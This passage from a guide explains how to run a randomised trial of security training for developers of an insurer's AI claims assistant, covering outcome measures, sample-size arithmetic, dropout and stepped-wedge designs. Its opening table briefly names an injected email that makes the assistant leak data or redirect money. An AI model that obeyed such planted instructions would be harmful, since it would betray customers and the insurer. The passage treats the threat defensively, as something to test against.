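| An email that makes the assistant leak data or redirect money | Expert review of permissions, which the tools then enforce | The danger often comes from a combination of actions that look harmless separately |
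| A small change that gives an agent new access | Training | Developers make such changes often, and an expert can't help if nobody notices that one is needed |
| A doubtful warning or an insecure suggestion from a coding model | Training, with an expert available for hard cases | Someone who knows the application has to decide whether the problem is real |

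## How to measure whether a training programme has worked

Suppose the insurer's developers take the 12-hour course, and a year later the claims assistant has fewer unnecessary permissions. The course may have caused this, but so may a better coding assistant or a strict new team lead. To find out, the insurer needs to compare its trained developers with similar ones who haven't taken the course yet.

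### Running a trial

1. Name one practice to change. "Better awareness" is too vague, but a tester can check whether developers give each of an agent's tools only the access its task requires. The insurer should decide how to score this before the course begins, because someone who chooses the scoring afterwards can pick the version that flatters the course. The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, asks researchers to say where readers can find their protocol and analysis plan.

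2. Record a baseline. Testers score each team's last ten changes to an agent. This shows whether the groups start out alike and whether there is much to improve.

3. Assign teams at random. Developers in the same team share code and advice, so a trained developer would pass on lessons to an untrained colleague. If managers choose, they may send the team with the worst recent audit, which would probably do better next time anyway because a very bad result is partly bad luck. Hydari and colleagues warn of a similar bias in phishing programmes, which train people because they have just failed. Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, recommend recruiting participants before the draw, so that its result can't influence who takes part. The other teams can take the course after the trial, or all teams can take it in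 staggered waves.

4. Measure blind. Someone outside the trial removes names, dates and comments that mention the course, then mixes the code from both groups. The testers score it and guess which group each piece came from. If they guess right much more often than chance would predict, the blinding has failed.

5. Measure again after one month and after six. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review, has moderate confidence that interactive exercises improve short-term performance but only limited confidence in their long-term effect, which few studies evaluate consistently.

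6. Count everyone enrolled. A developer who skips the course still belongs to the trained group in the analysis. The trial then measures the effect of offering the course, which is what the insurer pays for, and careful people who finish it can't make it look better than it is.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that susceptibility to phishing fell by 52% within six to eight months at an organisation with more than 1,300 employees. The whole workforce took part, so there was no comparison group to show how much of the fall came from the training and how much from other changes, such as easier test emails.

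### What to count

| Measure | What it can show | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | Who took the course | It measures compliance with a training policy, and people can attend without learning |
| Quiz score | What developers remember when asked | They may not think of it while working |
| Threat models completed | Whether teams do the exercise | A team can copy an old one and change the name |
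| Excess permissions in agent configurations | Access that an agent has but doesn't need | A simple count treats harmless and dangerous permissions alike |
| Flaws found by independent testers | How secure the code is | The number depends on the testers' skill and time, and on the size of the program |
| Time to repair | How quickly teams fix known flaws | The average usually leaves out flaws that are still open |
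| Incidents | Actual harm | They are rare, and teams don't notice or report all of them |

Counts of flaws that teams report themselves are especially misleading. Suppose an untrained team's application has 20 flaws and the team finds 30% of them, so it reports six. A trained team's application has only 14, but the team looks harder and finds 60%, so it reports eight. The trained team appears worse although its application has 30% fewer flaws. Independent testers who find half the flaws in each application would report ten and seven, correctly showing that the trained team's application has fewer. Incident reports have the same problem, since a team with better logs will discover leaks that another team never notices.

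Average repair times can make a team look better than it is. A team that fixes nine trivial flaws in a day each and leaves a dangerous one open for three months has an average repair time of one day, because the average leaves out flaws that are still open. A better measure would be the share of serious flaws that each team fixes within 30 days, counting any flaw still open after 30 days as a failure.

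A measure also becomes less reliable when people earn rewards for improving it. *Security Incentivization* (Rass, Pinzger and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 student teams that built multiplayer games. Eight teams could earn bonus points for better results from security scanners, and six for better general code quality. The scanners reported a median of 0.05 problems per line of code for the first group and 0.08 for the second. The first group was therefore judged by the same kind of results it was rewarded for improving. The study tested rewards rather than training, but an evaluation of training could have the same weakness.

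The number of problems per line falls when a team fixes problems, but also when it adds code that triggers no warnings. According to the paper's abstract, code volume grew similarly in both groups. But in the paper's regression, the security group had about 50% more server code and 79% more app code by the last sprint. The security teams were also larger, averaging 6.5 members compared with 5.3. Part of the difference in problems per line may therefore come from more code rather than fewer problems. The scanners also counted some general quality problems, so a lower rate didn't always mean safer code.

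For the insurer, the best main outcome to measure is probably excess permissions, scored by independent testers according to what an attacker could do with them. Permission to change a customer's bank account should count for much more than permission to read an outdated price list. Testers may disagree about which permissions a task requires, so two of them should score each change separately and compare their reasons. Attendance and quiz scores can still help explain a disappointing result by showing whether developers missed the course, didn't understand it or didn't apply it.

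### How many developers a trial needs

Suppose the insurer also gives each developer a practical exercise marked out of 20, with a standard deviation of four points. A medium effect, half a standard deviation, is then two points. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give a formula for the number of people needed in each group:

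n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.5² ≈ 63

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. An exact calculation gives 64.

This assumes that developers' scores are independent, but members of a team tend to score similarly because they share habits and a team lead. The within-team correlation measures this similarity. If it is 0.1 and each team has eight members, the trial needs 1.7 times as many people (1 + 7 × 0.1). Each group then needs 109 people, or 14 teams, for a total of 28 teams.

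Nobody knows the right correlation for this kind of exercise in advance. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most values lie between 0 and 0.20. A workplace trial in healthcare, *Working conditions of healthcare workers and clients' satisfaction with care*, assumed 0.037, based on a study of Italian public servants. The choice makes a considerable difference:

| Within-team correlation | People per group | Teams of eight per group |
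|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 8 |
| 0.037 | 81 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 109 | 14 |
| 0.2 | 154 | 20 |

Adding teams helps more than adding people to existing teams. Hemming and Taljaard also recommend a statistical correction for trials with fewer than about 40 teams, so the insurer should allow for a few extra teams.

Assuming a medium effect may be too optimistic. The meta-analysis by Prümmer and colleagues found an average effect of 0.36 on behaviour, and Naqvi and colleagues advise treating published effects as upper bounds because journals favour significant results. If the true effect is 0.3, a trial with 64 independent people per group has only about a 40% chance of detecting it. The trial would need 176 people per group for an 80% chance, or 38 teams of eight per group after the adjustment for teams.

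If the insurer compares the course with a one-line security reminder rather than no training, the difference is likely to be even smaller. To detect an effect of 0.2, the trial would need 84 teams in each group, so several companies would have to run it together. Few security researchers have run studies this large. *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies (Extended Version)* (2020) found that most samples had fewer than 100 people and that almost no studies could reliably detect a small effect.

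Testing developers before the course as well as after it can reduce the number of people the trial needs. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.7, comparing improvements instead of final scores reduces that number by 40% (2 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.6), before the adjustment for teams. If the correlation is below 0.5, comparing improvements requires more people, because subtracting one unreliable score from another adds noise.

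### When people drop out

The calculations above give the number of people whose results the insurer needs at the end. In the second version of SecureAI, only five of the 30 people who enrolled took the final test, or one in six. At that rate, the insurer would have to enrol 240 people to get 40 answers, and a trial that needs 109 results per group would have to enrol 654 people in each.

If the developers who drop out of a course differ from those who stay, the results can be misleading, and enrolling more people doesn't fix this. Suppose ten of 30 developers would score 16 on the exercise and the other 20 would score 10, an average of 12. The course teaches them nothing, but ten of the weaker developers drop out, so the average among the remaining 20 is 13. If nobody drops out of a similar untrained group, the course appears to have raised scores by a point. With ten times as many developers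 and the same pattern of dropping out, the error would still be one point.

Measuring ordinary work is useful because it includes developers who didn't finish the course or don't answer surveys. Testers can still examine the permissions those developers set last week. Some people will still leave the company or move to other teams. The insurer should report how many left each group and why, and check whether its conclusion would still hold if the missing trained developers had done badly.

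### Why catastrophes cannot be the outcome

The insurer would most like to know whether training prevents disasters, but they are so rare that a trial would have to be very large to show it. Suppose 1% of applications have a serious incident each year and training halves the risk. Naqvi and colleagues' formula for comparing two proportions gives a trial size of about 4,700 applications in each group, followed for a year. If the yearly risk were one in 10,000, the trial would need about 470,000 in each group.

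Even these numbers are right only if applications fail independently. If a shared component brought down thousands of them at once, the trial would have data on only one independent event. With four applications, each with a 1% annual risk of a serious incident, the insurer has a 96% chance of a year without one (0.99⁴). If training halves the risk, the chance is 98%, so a year without a serious incident is almost no evidence that the course worked.

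Ho and colleagues cite a study by Kweon and others of 7,089 Korean organisations, in which those that spent more time on security training had fewer security incidents. But those organisations may also have spent more on technical protection, so the correlation doesn't show that training reduced incidents.

It is more practical to test conditions that would allow a serious failure or make it worse:

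- how many forbidden requests the agent's tools carry out when a test program takes the place of the model
- how much money or how many customer records the agent could move before a limit stops it
- how long a team takes to notice a planted fault and restore a clean version in a drill

These measures are defensible because each is clearly linked to harm, but the tests cover only the attack routes that testers have thought of. Halving the number of dangerous permissions doesn't halve the risk, since an attacker may need only one.

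### A company with four teams

Suppose the insurer has only four teams of eight developers and one instructor, who can train one team per quarter. It can draw the order at random and use the teams that are still waiting as the comparison. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. In the second quarter, for example, one team has taken the course and three haven't:

| Order drawn | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
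|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First team | Untrained | Trained | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Second team | Untrained | Untrained | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Third team | Untrained | Untrained | Untrained | Trained | Trained |
| Fourth team | Untrained | Untrained | Untrained | Untrained | Trained |

Brown and Lilford (2006), in *The stepped wedge trial design*, consider the design particularly suitable when people expect a measure to do more good than harm, or can't introduce it everywhere at once. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* warns that researchers can't justify delaying a measure only to study it unless there is real doubt about its benefit. If a training programme has only one instructor, though, some teams have to wait anyway. *The efficacy of Protected Mealtimes in hospitalised patients* describes a small trial of this kind, in which three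 hospital wards adopted a mealtime policy one week apart.

Each quarter, an outside tester scores five randomly chosen changes from each team without knowing which teams have taken the course. At an hour per change, this takes 100 hours over the five quarters. The insurer should compare trained and untrained teams within the same quarter. If it only compared each team before and after its own course, it might credit the course with an improvement that came from a new coding assistant introduced in the third quarter.

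With only four teams, even a clear result would be weak evidence. If the insurer trained two teams and left two untrained, it could choose the trained pair in only six ways. The lowest possible p-value would be one in three, because two of those six, the actual choice and its opposite, would give equally large differences. According to Hemming and Taljaard, a p-value below 0.05 requires at least four teams per group. Staggering the training helps, since four teams can take the course in 24 different orders. The lowest possible p-value is then 1/24, or 4.2%, but only if the actual order fits the results better than all the others. Ordinary variation between teams will often prevent this when the benefit is moderate.

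The trial also can't separate the effect of the lessons' content from the effect of being reminded that security matters, or show that the course would work at another company. A single event, such as the departure of one team's best developer, could reverse the result. Teams that are waiting may learn from colleagues who have finished, which would make the course look less useful than it is. The comparison ends in the fifth quarter, when everyone has been trained, so the trial can't show how long any benefit lasts.

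The insurer can still use the trial to decide whether to keep the course, provided it sets a rule in advance. It might keep the course if trained teams leave at least a third fewer dangerous permissions than waiting teams and at least three of the four improve. Otherwise, it could use the course's 384 hours of developer time (32 × 12) for restricted tools and design reviews.
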